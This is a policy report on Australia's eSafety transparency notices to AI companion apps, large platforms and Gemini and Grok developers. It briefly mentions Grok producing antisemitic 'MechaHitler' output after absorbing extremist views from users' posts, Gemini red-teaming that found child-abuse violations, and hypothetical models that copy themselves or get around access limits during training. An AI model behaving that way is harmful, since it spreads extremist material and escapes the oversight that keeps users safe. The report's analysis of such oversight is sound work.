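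Germany had similar trouble under its Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which required large platforms to report complaints about illegal content. For the first half of 2018, Facebook reported complaints about only 1,704 items, while Twitter and YouTube each reported more than 200,000. Facebook had counted complaints made through a special form that was hard to find, but left out many that arrived through its ordinary reporting tools. The Federal Office of Justice fined it €2 million in July 2019 for the incomplete count.

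Most of the European problems look like careless reporting or mismatched counting rather than lies. The Commission's experience suggests that a shared template does not fix them by itself. Someone also has to check the answers against another record, and eSafety usually publishes too little for outsiders to do that.

### What keeps the answers honest

By November 2026, after four years of sending these questions, Inman Grant thought company assurances were not enough. She wanted regulators to have stronger technical skills and a clearer view of online services' systems, processes and outcomes, Telecompaper reported.

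In earlier remarks, which appear in eSafety's *Log 199 Document Set* (2026), she credited the notices with revealing how recommender systems work but said that technical audits could reveal more. She mentioned audits that read a service's code, query it through its programming interface, or collect what it displays. She said all three would take "a significant scaling of skills and capability". eSafety already does more than ask questions when it enforces the ban on accounts for under-16s. Inman Grant told the Senate that its investigators were "testing claims" in that work.

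A company that gives eSafety a false answer risks a civil penalty of up to A$825,000. How much this deters a company depends on its chance of being caught. If that chance is one in ten, the expected penalty is only A$82,500. There is little evidence so far of how well the threat of a penalty works. The court penalty against X did not cover false answers, and eSafety learned of X's wrong answer only because X admitted it.

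Repeated questions make lying harder, since each answer has to fit the previous ones. The periodic answers also suggest that companies do not simply report what the regulator wants to hear. In eSafety's *Tech giants are still making minimal efforts to tackle the growing scourge*, Inman Grant complained that the companies had taken few steps in the two to three years since eSafety first questioned them. They could have avoided that criticism by inventing progress. After a later round, eSafety reported improvements, which Inman Grant called "more incremental than monumental". But repeated questions cannot expose a company that gives the same wrong answer every six months, because its answers will be consistent.

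Evidence from outside the companies is the best check on their answers, but eSafety has little of it for the AI companion apps. It asked 1,950 children what chatbots had done, not what safeguards they had. Of the children who had ever used an AI companion or assistant, 4% said one had shared a nude image or video with them, and 3% said one had suggested it was okay to do something that might hurt them. eSafety reported these results for companions and general assistants together, so they do not show how often any of the four apps was responsible.

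The survey is also too small to assess each app separately. About 98 of the children had used Character.AI, about 20 Chai, 8 Chub AI and 6 Nomi. Even if one in ten children who used Nomi had seen something harmful there, a group of six would more often than not include none of those who had.

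## What was done with the answers

eSafety cannot use a transparency notice to make a company fix a gap that its answers reveal. Any improvement has to come from the company's own decision, from binding rules such as the codes and standards, or from pressure by people who read the published summary.

### What the AI companion companies changed

By March 2026, when eSafety published its findings on AI companions, all four companies had changed their services in some way:

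| Company | Change | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Chub AI | Withdrew from Australia | 1 October 2025 |
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s | Announced 29 October 2025, to take effect by 25 November |
| Character.AI | Introduced age checks for Australian users | Early 2026 |
| Chai | Ended free access in Australia | 8 March 2026 |
| Nomi | Added a hidden instruction telling its companions to reject child abuse content and encouragement of self-harm | After September 2025 |

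Four of these five changes limit who can use a service, and the fifth, Nomi's instruction, was meant to change what the chatbot says. Chai and Character.AI also reported smaller changes of that kind, made or planned. Chai's included redirecting certain harmful prompts, and Character.AI was developing sentiment analysis. Keeping children out may be the fastest way to protect them, but it doesn't help an adult who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts.

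eSafety gives two dates for the end of under-18 chat on Character.AI. In its guide to the app, eSafety uses the company's date of 25 November 2025, while in the findings eSafety says that the change reached Australian users in early 2026, around the time the age checks arrived. If the earlier date is right, a child in Australia may for some weeks have been able to keep chatting by claiming to be an adult.

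### Whether the notices caused the changes

In its press release, eSafety called the changes "positive developments" and presented them as having happened since the companies received their notices. That timing is wrong for Chub AI, which left 15 days before eSafety gave it the notice. According to eSafety's April 2026 brief, the company decided to leave while it was discussing the Expectations' requirements with eSafety. Character.AI had a draft of its notice by mid-September. If Chub AI had one too, the prospect of having to answer may have influenced its decision.

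Character.AI made its announcement 13 days after receiving the notice. Its answers were not due for at least another two weeks, and eSafety did not publish them for five months, so neither the answers nor the publicity can have caused the change. The questions might have caused it, but the company was under heavier pressure at home. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) notes that the number of suits had been growing for a year.

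US authorities were also pressing Character.AI to explain how its chatbots interacted with children (Hersey and Whitford, 2025, *Character.AI to stop children from chatting with bots after regulatory feedback*). The company mentioned questions from regulators and an "evolving landscape around AI and teens", according to the summary in MLex's *Character.AI to introduce age assurance, block under-18s from general chat* (2025). So official questions probably played a part, but there is no sign that the Australian ones mattered most.

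Chai ended free access one day before new Australian codes on age-restricted material took effect on 9 March 2026. The codes required AI companion services either to stop their chatbots from producing sexually explicit material or to check users' ages. The timing suggests that Chai was responding to the codes rather than to the questions it had received five months earlier. A paywall is a poor substitute for an age check, since children can still get access if someone pays for them.

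The evidence that the notices had an effect is strongest for Nomi. eSafety had asked how Nomi prevented its models from producing child abuse material and encouraging self-harm, and the new instruction covers both. This match is better evidence than timing alone. But such an instruction takes almost no effort to add, and eSafety's findings don't include a test of whether Nomi's companions follow it.

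If the answers are true, comparing a company's practices before and after a notice can show that something changed, but not what the company would have done without the notice. That would require looking at similar companies that did not receive one.

Shortly before the codes took effect, Reuters reviewed the 50 most popular AI tools and found that more than half had taken no visible steps to comply, according to Mysterium VPN. By 9 March, three of the four companies that received notices had taken such a step, counting Chub AI's withdrawal. That is a higher proportion than Reuters found, but the comparison is rough, and four companies are too few to show whether the notices made a difference. If notices had no effect and each company had a 50% chance of acting, at least three of the four would still act 31% of the time. Chai also acted so late that Reuters might have counted it as inactive.

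eSafety could produce better evidence by drawing up a shortlist of eight similar companies, choosing four at random to receive notices, and checking all eight a year later for visible changes. It would take several rounds to learn much, but eSafety already limits most rounds to about four recipients, so it would not have to send any more notices than it does now.

### Which gaps the large platforms closed

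The periodic notices repeat their questions, so they give a clearer record of what changed. In the second report, which covered January to June 2025, Microsoft said it had expanded hash-matching on OneDrive and now checked Outlook attachments sent from anywhere, not only from North America. Discord had started to match known abuse videos. Apple had switched on its nudity warnings by default for users who gave their age as under 13, and eSafety reported that Apple planned to do the same for all under-18s.

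Publicity from the first periodic report probably did not prompt these changes, because eSafety did not publish the report until August 2025, after the second reporting period had ended. Publicity from earlier rounds may have helped, though slowly, since eSafety had pointed out the gap in Microsoft's scanning of OneDrive in December 2022. The binding standards on unlawful material, which took effect in December 2024, just before the second reporting period began, are another likely cause. Both the standards and the notices pushed companies to detect known abuse material, so the answers don't show how much each contributed.

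Other gaps were still open in the first half of 2025. Apple still had no tools to find new abuse images on any of its services, and Google had none on Gmail, Meet, Chat or Messages. Most video-calling services still did nothing to detect live abuse, and several companies did not use language analysis to catch sexual extortion. eSafety had given a number of the companies the extortionists' usual scripts and fake images, and Inman Grant said "it beggars belief" that they had not used them. Most of these gaps remained in the second half of 2025, according to the third report. AdNews reported that many platforms had declined to address them.

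Companies mostly fixed the problems that were easiest to fix. Microsoft already had hash-matching and only had to apply it more widely, and Discord was already matching images before it started matching videos. Detecting live abuse or extortion means analysing private calls and conversations, which produces more false alarms and raises stronger privacy objections. Inman Grant blamed the lack of progress on "a failure of industry will, not of technical capability". Microsoft had introduced a tool for video calls on Teams by the end of 2025, which supports her view, at least for services without end-to-end encryption.

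### How eSafety used the answers

eSafety's work on age checks shows how one set of answers can feed into later regulation. In late 2024, eSafety sent information requests to the companies behind YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat, Reddit, Discord and Twitch. It asked how many Australian children used their services and how they enforced their own age limits. It published the results in February 2025 in a report called *Behind the Screen*.

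Parliament passed the ban on social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, before the report was published, so the report cannot have prompted it. eSafety says the report informed its work on the ban, which took effect in December 2025. The report concluded that relying only on the age users give at sign-up "appears to be both flawed and inadequate", and eSafety quoted this a year later when it criticised the AI companion companies.

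To enforce the ban, eSafety gathered new evidence under separate powers. By April 2026 it had sent 27 compulsory notices to ten platforms and was testing the services itself. It published the total number of accounts the platforms had removed or restricted, but not the figure for each platform. It claimed public interest immunity over the individual figures, a ground for withholding information from Parliament, because releasing them might harm its investigations. The public may therefore be less likely to see answers that eSafety might need as evidence.

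No enforcement case under the codes and standards is known to have relied on answers to a transparency notice. In the best-documented example of eSafety getting binding changes, which involved Roblox, eSafety relied on its own tests. Roblox promised safety improvements in 2025 after long discussions with eSafety. In early 2026 the regulator told the company that it would test whether the improvements worked, as it announced in *Roblox on notice over ongoing concerns about online child grooming*. The tests found that adults could still send connection requests to young children without a parent's consent, and that anyone on Roblox could see children's profiles and lists of connections.

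In August 2026, Roblox signed an undertaking that eSafety can ask the Federal Court to enforce. Roblox had three months to stop adults from contacting children they did not know unless a parent consented, make children's accounts private by default, and improve its system for reporting abuse. It also had to hire an independent auditor to assess its safety measures. According to The Straits Times' *Australia secures court-enforceable child safety undertaking from Roblox* (2026), this was the first time eSafety had required a technology company to do so. Roblox maintained that it was already complying with the law.

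Roblox had also received a transparency notice in April, but eSafety mentioned the notice only as separate work when it announced the undertaking. When eSafety published the gaming answers in October, it noted that some platforms had added safety measures since April. The Queenslander traced some of Roblox's measures to the undertaking. Someone who compared Roblox before and after the notice without knowing about the undertaking would give the notice too much credit.

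eSafety says that it draws on the AI companion answers when it monitors compliance with the codes. They can help it decide which companies to investigate, but they are weak evidence of a breach. The answers describe July to September 2025, and the codes on pornography and self-harm took effect the following March. If eSafety wanted to prove that Nomi was breaking those codes, it would need newer evidence.

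The standards on unlawful material already applied in 2025, and eSafety says they require AI companion services to report both known and new child abuse material. Character.AI answered that it did not notify the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children of new material in prompts. This may have been a breach unless the company reported the material to someone else, but eSafety does not appear to have taken public action over it.

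eSafety may have seen the four AI companion companies as less urgent than other services because they had answered its questions and made some changes. Two months after the new codes began, eSafety (2026) used them to issue a formal direction to a "nudify" service, which creates fake nude images of real people. It said it would take a strong stance on high-risk services that are unwilling to cooperate.

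### Journalists, legislators, researchers and courts

Journalists are the most visible users of the published summaries. Biometric Update's *Companion chatbots not doing enough to protect kids* opened with eSafety's main conclusions about the AI companion apps, and *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse* (Stanciuc, 2026) covered the third periodic report. Such coverage reaches people who would never read eSafety's reports, but a journalist who relies on the summary cannot tell whether the answers are true. Reuters did more to check compliance by looking at 50 AI tools itself.

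Legislators have also acted on AI companions, though apparently not because of the notices. In October 2026, the House of Representatives amended the Digital Duty of Care bill to cover chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and encourage a child to depend on them in place of human relationships. Kate Chaney, an independent member, proposed the amendment with the government's support. The amendment did not ban children from using chatbots, according to Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions*.

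Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the government acted after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had raised concern about children who saw a chatbot as their "best friend". Albanese referred to "the stories we hear". He could have learned little about dependence from the companies' published answers, because eSafety's report had no section on it. eSafety's survey of children came closer to measuring it, finding that 20% of those who had used an AI companion or assistant used one at least daily, and 22% had talked to one about their feelings or problems in their lives. If eSafety had asked the companies how many children used their apps for several hours a day, Parliament would have had figures on the problem it was trying to solve.

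There is much less evidence that researchers or courts have used the answers. The European studies of content moderation had millions of individual decisions to analyse. By contrast, eSafety's summaries are detailed enough to follow one company's progress but give researchers little to test independently.

The court cases over X's notice were about whether X had to answer and how fully it did, so the judges did not have to decide whether Twitter was safe. American families sued Character.AI in 2024 and 2025, before eSafety had published anything about the company, so the answers cannot have prompted those suits. The answers could still help in later cases, for instance by showing which safeguards a company said it had on a given date.

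### When a company leaves

Chub AI's withdrawal reduced one risk, because Australian children can no longer open the app in the normal way. eSafety's survey suggests that about 10,000 of them had used it, although that estimate rests on only about eight respondents. Australian adults have also lost access, including those who used the app lawfully.

But Chub AI did not have to make its product safer to leave Australia. It had no checks on its models' output when it left, and users in other countries were no better protected, nor were Australians who used a VPN to get around the block.

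eSafety also lost most of its influence over the company. Chub AI did answer the notice after it left, but the notice required only one report. A company with no Australian customers has little to lose from bad publicity there, and an Australian court may find it hard to collect a penalty from a small American firm with no business in the country. It is also harder for Australians to see what Chub AI does now. eSafety's report cites the company's terms of service, with a note that the website is no longer available in Australia.

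## Whether the notices reach frontier AI developers

Most of the models behind the AI companion apps came from other developers, so eSafety could learn more about them by questioning those developers directly. It had already tried this in March 2024, when it sent notices about terrorist and violent extremist material to six companies. Google answered questions about its chatbot, Gemini. X challenged its notice, which covered the Grok chatbot, and eSafety has never published any answers from X. eSafety said it asked Meta only a few questions about Meta AI because the company had not yet launched it in Australia. eSafety issued 35 notices up to mid-April 2026, none of them to OpenAI or Anthropic.

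### What Google disclosed about Gemini

Google replied on 22 May 2024. Its answers describe Gemini, which it called Bard until February 2024, over the eleven months from 1 April 2023 to 29 February 2024. They fill about ten pages of eSafety's *Summary of industry responses to mandatory transparency notices* (2025). eSafety asked about child abuse material as well as extremism, and Google treated the two differently:

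| | Child abuse material | Extremist material |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Hash-matching, classifiers and a filter for links to known material | Filters for links to known and recently removed material, plus internal tools |
| Images uploaded by users | Hash-matching | A classifier trained to spot breaches of Google's policies |
| Text prompts | Classifiers | No classifiers, according to eSafety |
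| Gemini's replies | Classifiers, including one for sexually explicit replies | Classifiers |
| Red-teaming | Found problems, after which Google blocked more terms | Found no vulnerabilities |

eSafety criticised Google for not checking uploaded images against known extremist ones. Google already did this on YouTube and Drive, using hashes from an industry forum, so it would probably have cost little to do the same on Gemini. But a picture on YouTube can reach a large audience, while a picture in a chatbot prompt reaches nobody else, so the gap matters less on Gemini.

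eSafety's criticism about text prompts is hard to reconcile with Google's answers. Google wrote that it used "prompt classifiers" to spot requests that could lead to a reply against its policies, including requests that "may result in violent content". These classifiers would have caught at least some extremist prompts. eSafety may have meant that Google had no classifier specifically for extremism.

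Google trained Gemini itself, so it could answer questions about training data that most of the AI companion companies could not. It disclosed that it removed child abuse material from the data but deliberately left in some other harmful content so that the model could recognise it and respond properly. Other developers could answer the same question about their own models.

eSafety got its most informative answer about red-teaming by asking twice. When it first asked what Google did about weaknesses that testers found, Google replied that it "may make changes" before release, which any company could say. After a follow-up question, Google disclosed that testers had found violations related to child abuse, though none that it would have had to report to the authorities. It had responded by adding terms to a blocklist. That is a limited fix, with the same weakness as Chub AI's list of banned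 words.

Google told eSafety that red-teaming for extremism had found no vulnerabilities, "indicating that no changes were needed". Google had thousands of prompts designed to provoke unsafe replies, and it measured how often Gemini's replies still broke the rules with its protections switched on. But eSafety published no such rate, and Google wrote only that the prompts "may include" ones meant to produce extremist content, so readers cannot tell how hard the tests were.

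Google also hired outside testers. Those who examined the Gemini Ultra model chose their own methods and wrote their reports independently of Google. Their findings would be better evidence than Google's description of its own work, and eSafety could ask for them in a later notice. Some other outside testing focused less on safety. One group of 120 "power users, key influencers and thought-leaders" also assessed Gemini's coding ability and factual accuracy.

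eSafety published Google's answers on 6 March 2025, a year after the reporting period ended. By then, Google had released several newer models.

### What the complaint figures show

Press coverage of eSafety's report focused on two numbers. China Daily (2025) reported that Google had received 258 complaints about suspected extremist deepfakes made with Gemini, and 86 about child abuse material. Both numbers match the report, but China Daily described the 258 complaints incorrectly.

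Google asked eSafety for a correction in May 2025. In July, eSafety's *Addendum to transparency report and key findings* (2025) explained that the 258 were complaints Google had reviewed under its "Dangerous Content" policies, which cover more than extremism. Nobody outside Google knows how many concerned extremism. eSafety had mentioned these policies deep in its March report, but left them out of the summary, which journalists were more likely to read.

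Gemini's complaint form made it difficult to count complaints precisely. Users could click a "thumbs down" button and choose "offensive/unsafe", "not factually correct" or "other", or fill in a separate form for legal issues. Neither "extremism" nor "child abuse" was among the thumbs-down options, so Google had to sort the complaints itself. Its child safety team reviewed the 86 complaints about child abuse, and eSafety did not correct that figure. The figure of 258 covers a much broader category, so it doesn't show that Gemini produced more extremist material than child abuse material.

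Neither number shows how much harmful material Gemini produced. Some complaints may have been mistaken, so the true figure could be lower. It could also be much higher, because someone who asks a chatbot for terrorist propaganda and gets it has no reason to complain. Complaints therefore tend to miss deliberate misuse, which was eSafety's main worry.

Readers would also need to know how much people used Gemini. The 258 complaints would amount to about one per 4,000 conversations if people had a million conversations with it during the period, but about one per 4 million if they had a billion.

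A count of confirmed cases would have been more useful because it would have given a minimum. eSafety asked for one, but Google was unable to provide it for either kind of material. For child abuse material, eSafety could have asked how many of Google's reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children came from Gemini. Google wrote that it reported confirmed material to the center, so it should have records of those reports.

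The figures show that people could complain from within Gemini and that some did. Google could not show the same for its Messages app, where it received no reports of child abuse.

The addendum also corrected eSafety's account of Google Drive. eSafety had criticised Google for detecting only exact copies of known extremist videos. After eSafety published that criticism, Google disclosed that it also had a tool on Drive for finding partial matches, which it had left out of its original answers. A company that knows eSafety will publish its answers has more reason to correct errors that harm its reputation than errors in its favour.

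### X's challenge over Grok

X received its notice on the same day as Google. Grok was available on X, but its developer was xAI, then a separate company also controlled by Elon Musk. X might therefore have had the same difficulty as Chai, which had to answer for safeguards that another company ran.

X did not answer the notice and asked the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (now the Administrative Review Tribunal) to review eSafety's decision to send it. According to Capital Brief's *X looks to clarify power of eSafety online safety laws*, X also wanted the Federal Court to clarify eSafety's powers, and the two sides had until 6 September 2024 to jointly ask the court to answer questions in the dispute. The Tribunal heard the case in July 2025.

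The Act lets eSafety set the "manner and form" of a company's report. According to eSafety's *Legal proceedings involving eSafety*, the main issue was whether this power allows the regulator to ask questions at all and, if so, whether it can ask about a particular topic such as extremism. The answer mattered well beyond Grok because, without set questions, each company could write its own account of how it met the Expectations, and readers would have little hope of comparing them.

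The hearing came days after Grok had called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments on X over 16 hours. xAI apologised and blamed outdated code that had made Grok susceptible to extremist views in users' posts. The Guardian's *AI chatbot 'MechaHitler' could be making content considered violent extremism* (2025) reports that expert witnesses disagreed about whether such output could count as extremist material.

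Chris Berg, an economics professor who gave evidence for X, argued that material is extremist because of the intent behind it. He said a language model has no intent, so only the user's intent can count. Nicolas Suzor, a law professor who gave evidence for eSafety, replied that humans influence an AI system "all the way down". He found intent in the decisions of the people who build and adjust it, including Musk's efforts to make Grok less "woke". Suzor thought some of Grok's recent output fitted the definitions of extremist material.

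Berg's argument fits only part of the description that eSafety gave companies in the notices. One item covers material that encourages violence "with the intention of advancing a political, religious or ideological cause", but another covers material that has the effect of promoting violent extremism, "whether intentionally or unintentionally". A chatbot's reply could fall under the second item even if nobody intended that effect.

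His argument would also mean, oddly, that a reply from Grok praising terrorists would not count as extremist if the user had asked a harmless question, because neither the user nor the model would have had the necessary intent. eSafety did not need to settle this point to ask useful questions. X could explain how it stopped people from making propaganda with Grok even if only the users, and not Grok, could have extremist aims.

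Grok also came up at the hearing as a possible safety tool. X believed that its Grok Analyse feature, which gives users context about a post, could help address extremist material. Suzor said that after the events of the previous week he "would just not trust Grok at all". Berg replied that the feature had not received the changes that caused the chatbot's outburst. If he was right, an answer about "Grok" might not hold for every feature, so eSafety would have to ask about each one separately.

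By late February 2026, the Tribunal had decided that eSafety has the power to ask questions but must frame them by reference to the Expectations. Each question probably has to relate to something in the Expectations, not just to a topic such as extremism. The Tribunal sent the decision about X's notice back to eSafety for reconsideration. eSafety did not mention intent in its summary of the ruling, so the experts' disagreement may not have affected the outcome.

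There is no sign that eSafety has since sent X a new version of the notice. Its April 2026 brief mentioned none, and in November 2026 eSafety listed no answers from X among the results of that round. By then, X had avoided giving a public account of Grok's safeguards for 32 months. In May 2026 the Federal Court ordered X to pay a penalty over the 2023 notice, but eSafety has listed no enforcement action over this one. Meanwhile, people had used Grok to create sexual images of others without their consent, according to Information Age's *X wins lawsuit against Australia's eSafety Commissioner*.

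### Why eSafety did not question the makers of ChatGPT and Grok

In October 2025, eSafety chose four AI companion companies to receive notices and left out the most widely used chatbots. It prepared an explanation in case the question came up at a parliamentary hearing in May 2026. It cited some of its usual criteria, including how many Australians use a service and how much safety information the company has already published, and its preference for four recipients per round, which is meant to avoid delay. On Grok, it added that it had already given X a notice about pro-terror material.

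The number of users was a strong reason to include ChatGPT. In eSafety's survey, 79% of children had used an AI companion or an AI assistant, but only 8% had used a companion, so at least 71% had used an assistant. One reason against including it is that large developers publish far more about safety than Nomi or Chub AI. But companies choose what to publish, and eSafety can use a notice to ask for information they have left out.

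eSafety usually limits a round of notices to four recipients, but the law doesn't require this, and it questioned seven companies in August 2022 and six in March 2024. Its concern about delay has some support. It took almost a year to publish the results of the March 2024 round, compared with five months for the AI companion round, though Telegram's late reply explains part of the difference. Even with a limit of four, eSafety could send a separate round of notices to four frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

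eSafety left itself that option, noting in the brief that it could give notices to more companies with AI capabilities "in due course". Its next notices, in April 2026, went to game companies, and no frontier developer appears to have received a notice about its AI models since. Google, Meta and Microsoft continued to report under the periodic notices, but the published answers are mainly about abuse on their email, storage, messaging and social media services.

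### Which subjects the Expectations cover

If eSafety has to base its questions on the Expectations, the Expectations limit what it can make a frontier developer disclose. They apply to services that people in Australia can use, and they mainly concern those people's safety. The Act defines online safety for Australians as their capacity "to use social media services and electronic services in a safe manner".

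The type of service also matters. In August 2026 Justice Elizabeth Raper held that X could not be both a "social media service" and a "relevant electronic service", a category that includes messaging. She was ruling on an industry standard, not on the Expectations, which cover both types of service and many other websites and apps. Moving between these categories would not by itself exempt a chatbot from the Expectations, but eSafety might need separate notices for Grok on X and Grok's own app.

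No court has decided how far the Expectations extend into the work of an AI developer. The table gives a likely answer for five subjects, with examples of questions that eSafety could and could not ask:

| Subject | Covered? | Probably allowed | Probably not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbot output | Yes | How often does the chatbot encourage self-harm in your tests? | How does a version that Australians cannot use behave? |
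| Dangerous-capability testing | In doubt | Did you test whether the public chatbot would help to plan a terrorist attack? | Can an unreleased model copy itself to another computer? |
| Security of model weights | Mostly not | Has a security breach let people use the public chatbot without its filters? | How many employees can copy the weights? |
| Models used only inside the company | Mostly not | How well does your internal model filter the public chatbot's replies? | What do your engineers use the unreleased model for? |
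| Incidents during training | Mostly not | Did you find child abuse images in the public chatbot's training data? | Has a model got around its access limits during training? |

The notices most clearly reach frontier AI developers when the questions concern harmful output. eSafety questioned Google about Gemini in March 2024, two months before the Minister added generative AI to the Expectations, and Google answered. That addition strengthened the case for asking such questions. The case is weaker when a developer only supplies a model to another company. Australians who chatted with one of Chai's commercial models were using Chai's service, so eSafety might have to question Chai and not the developer.

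Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could do serious damage, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems. eSafety could argue that some of these tests are about extremist material. Its description of such material in the March 2024 notices included instructions for violence in support of a cause, which would cover a chatbot's explanation to a terrorist of how to make a nerve agent. eSafety also asked Google how the company tested Gemini for extremist content.

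A developer could object that the victims of such an attack would not be harmed by using the chatbot, so the tests have little to do with whether Australians can use it safely. This is unconvincing when eSafety asks what a public chatbot will tell people, because the Expectations also deal with unlawful material. The objection is much stronger for abilities that no user can reach, such as any ability an unreleased model has to do AI research on its own.

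eSafety can probably ask about tests that a company ran before releasing a product, as long as Australians later used it. Google told eSafety about outside testing of Gemini Advanced in 2023, although it did not release the product until February 2024.

Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, can run the model on their own computers without the developer's filters. But the stolen copy is not part of the developer's service, and the theft would not make the original chatbot any less safe to use. eSafety could argue that thieves might use the model to harm Australians. That reasoning would extend the Expectations to almost anything a technology company does.

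A model that only employees can use is not a service to Australians. eSafety seems to accept this limit, since it asked few questions about Meta AI, which Australians could not yet use. Chub AI's app, by contrast, was available in Australia throughout the reporting period and left the day after it ended. A frontier developer could therefore use its most capable model internally for months without having to answer questions about it. Internal models that protect a public service are an exception. For example, eSafety could ask about the classifiers that check Gemini's replies, because they affect what Gemini's users see.

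Incidents during training are hard to classify because training affects how the finished chatbot behaves. eSafety asked Google how it kept abuse material out of Gemini's training data, and could presumably ask whether the filters had ever failed. It would have less reason to ask about a model that gained internet access without permission during training, if the developer stopped this before any Australian used the model. Grok's antisemitic output was public, so eSafety could ask X what went wrong. If xAI had found and fixed the same fault before release, no users would have been harmed, and X could argue that the fault was outside eSafety's remit.

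These limits match the concerns eSafety raises about AI. The Queenslander's *Watchdog warns kids at risk from surging AI deepfakes* (2026) describes eSafety's submission to a parliamentary inquiry in October, which covered deepfakes, extremist propaganda, coercive control in abusive relationships, and victims who turn to chatbots instead of trained experts. These are all harms that people cause or suffer by using an AI tool.

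eSafety could still ask a developer to answer other questions voluntarily. In a separate case about a complaint to X, the Federal Court judge Justice Horan was "inclined to the view" that eSafety may make requests without immediate legal consequences in order to promote online safety. But he tied this to the same definition of online safety, so it gives eSafety little support for asking about stolen weights or training incidents. A developer could also simply decline to answer.

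## What frontier AI developers reveal when asked set questions

Other organisations have asked frontier developers about subjects that are probably outside eSafety's powers, such as the internal use of unreleased models. Most of these questionnaires are voluntary, and only about half of the companies answer them.

In an early example from 2023, the UK government asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park that November. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among those that did. The government suggested subjects to cover, such as testing and security, and left outside researchers to compare the replies. Because the government had asked for policies, the companies mostly described what they intended to do and said much less about what they had done.

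The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses a more structured questionnaire. In February 2025 it launched a voluntary reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative, and the first reports followed that year. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including risk assessment, security and incident management. The OECD publishes every submission in full, so readers can see a company's own words, which eSafety's summaries rarely include.

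The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of nine AI developers, gives companies credit for submitting a report to the OECD. Of the six based in G7 countries, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted reports, while Meta, Mistral and xAI did not.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, also runs its own survey for the scorecard. In April 2026 it emailed 35 questions to the nine companies. Nearly half were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, internal use and safety practices. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai replied. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered before. Fortune (2025) reported that five of eight companies responded for the previous edition.

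Seven outside experts graded the companies on their survey replies and on public evidence. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could not verify what the companies told it and had to assume that official reports were truthful.

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, though Z.ai in fifth scored only 0.01 points more than Alibaba in sixth. Answering the survey counts towards the grade, but only as one of 37 indicators. Companies with better practices are probably also more willing to describe them, so a voluntary survey tends to miss the developers that a regulator has most reason to question.

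A third voluntary exercise, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, measures how much developers disclose, not how safe they are. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), assessed 13 companies on 100 indicators. Seven companies submitted reports on their own flagship models, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

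The average score was 40 out of 100, which Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) describes as a significant fall from the year before. Training data and environmental impact were among the weak areas. Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers set stricter criteria for several indicators and scored four companies for the first time.

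The table shows which of FLI's nine companies took part in each exercise, and which received a compulsory order from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC):

| Company | OECD report | FLI survey, 2026 | Own report for the Transparency Index, 2025 | FTC order, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Received |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Received |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | None |
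| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Received |
| Z.ai | No (outside the G7) | Yes | Not scored | None |
| xAI | No | No | No | Received |
| Mistral | No | No | No | None |
| Alibaba | No (outside the G7) | No | No | None |
| DeepSeek | No (outside the G7) | No | No | None |

### What the FLI survey brought out

The most useful replies to FLI were short answers to narrow questions. FLI asked OpenAI whether outside testers had finished their safety tests before or after many teams inside the company began using the model, and OpenAI answered "After". FLI then recommended that OpenAI evaluate the risks of internal use before giving a model to most of its staff. A general question about responsible deployment would probably not have produced an answer so easy to act on.

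FLI also asked whether companies had a written policy requiring them to notify an outside authority if a model proved too dangerous to release. OpenAI said it had none. Google quoted its safety framework, under which it would "aim to share relevant information" with governments where this would help safety. OpenAI's answer sounds worse but is clearer, because Google's wording commits it to very little.

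OpenAI disclosed that it had not tested GPT-5.5, its flagship model at the time, with task-specific fine-tuning. In this kind of test, testers train a copy of a model to be good at something dangerous, such as designing a biological agent, to see how much a determined attacker could get out of it. OpenAI considered this unnecessary because it does not release the model's weights, so outsiders cannot retrain it that way. Instead, it tested a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The explanation is reasonable as long as nobody steals the weights, so whether OpenAI tested enough depends partly on its security.

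Some multiple-choice answers would have been misleading without the comments beside them. OpenAI ticked a box indicating that outside testers could publish their findings without its approval once the model was released, but explained in the comments that this applied only to tests of the released model. Testers who had early access needed approval to publish findings from that period. One of them, the nonprofit METR, published such findings and reported that OpenAI's review had not changed its conclusions.

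FLI asked whether the model that went through the final safety tests was the version released. Google chose the option that it had changed the model further and described all the changes in its documentation. It contradicted this answer in its comment, where it wrote that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro and that the summary in the model's documentation did not mention them. It pointed to a fuller report on an earlier model, Gemini 3.0 Pro.

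FLI also printed the answer about Gemini in OpenAI's column, so readers cannot tell what OpenAI said. eSafety made a similar error with Nomi's output checks. A regulator could prevent many such errors by sending each company a proof copy of its answers before publication.

Companies gave poor answers to questions about resources. FLI asked each company how many technical staff worked mainly on AI safety research, and only Z.ai gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI named two leaders and eight subteams or projects. Anthropic sent links to its research pages, and Meta named its teams and linked to a report.

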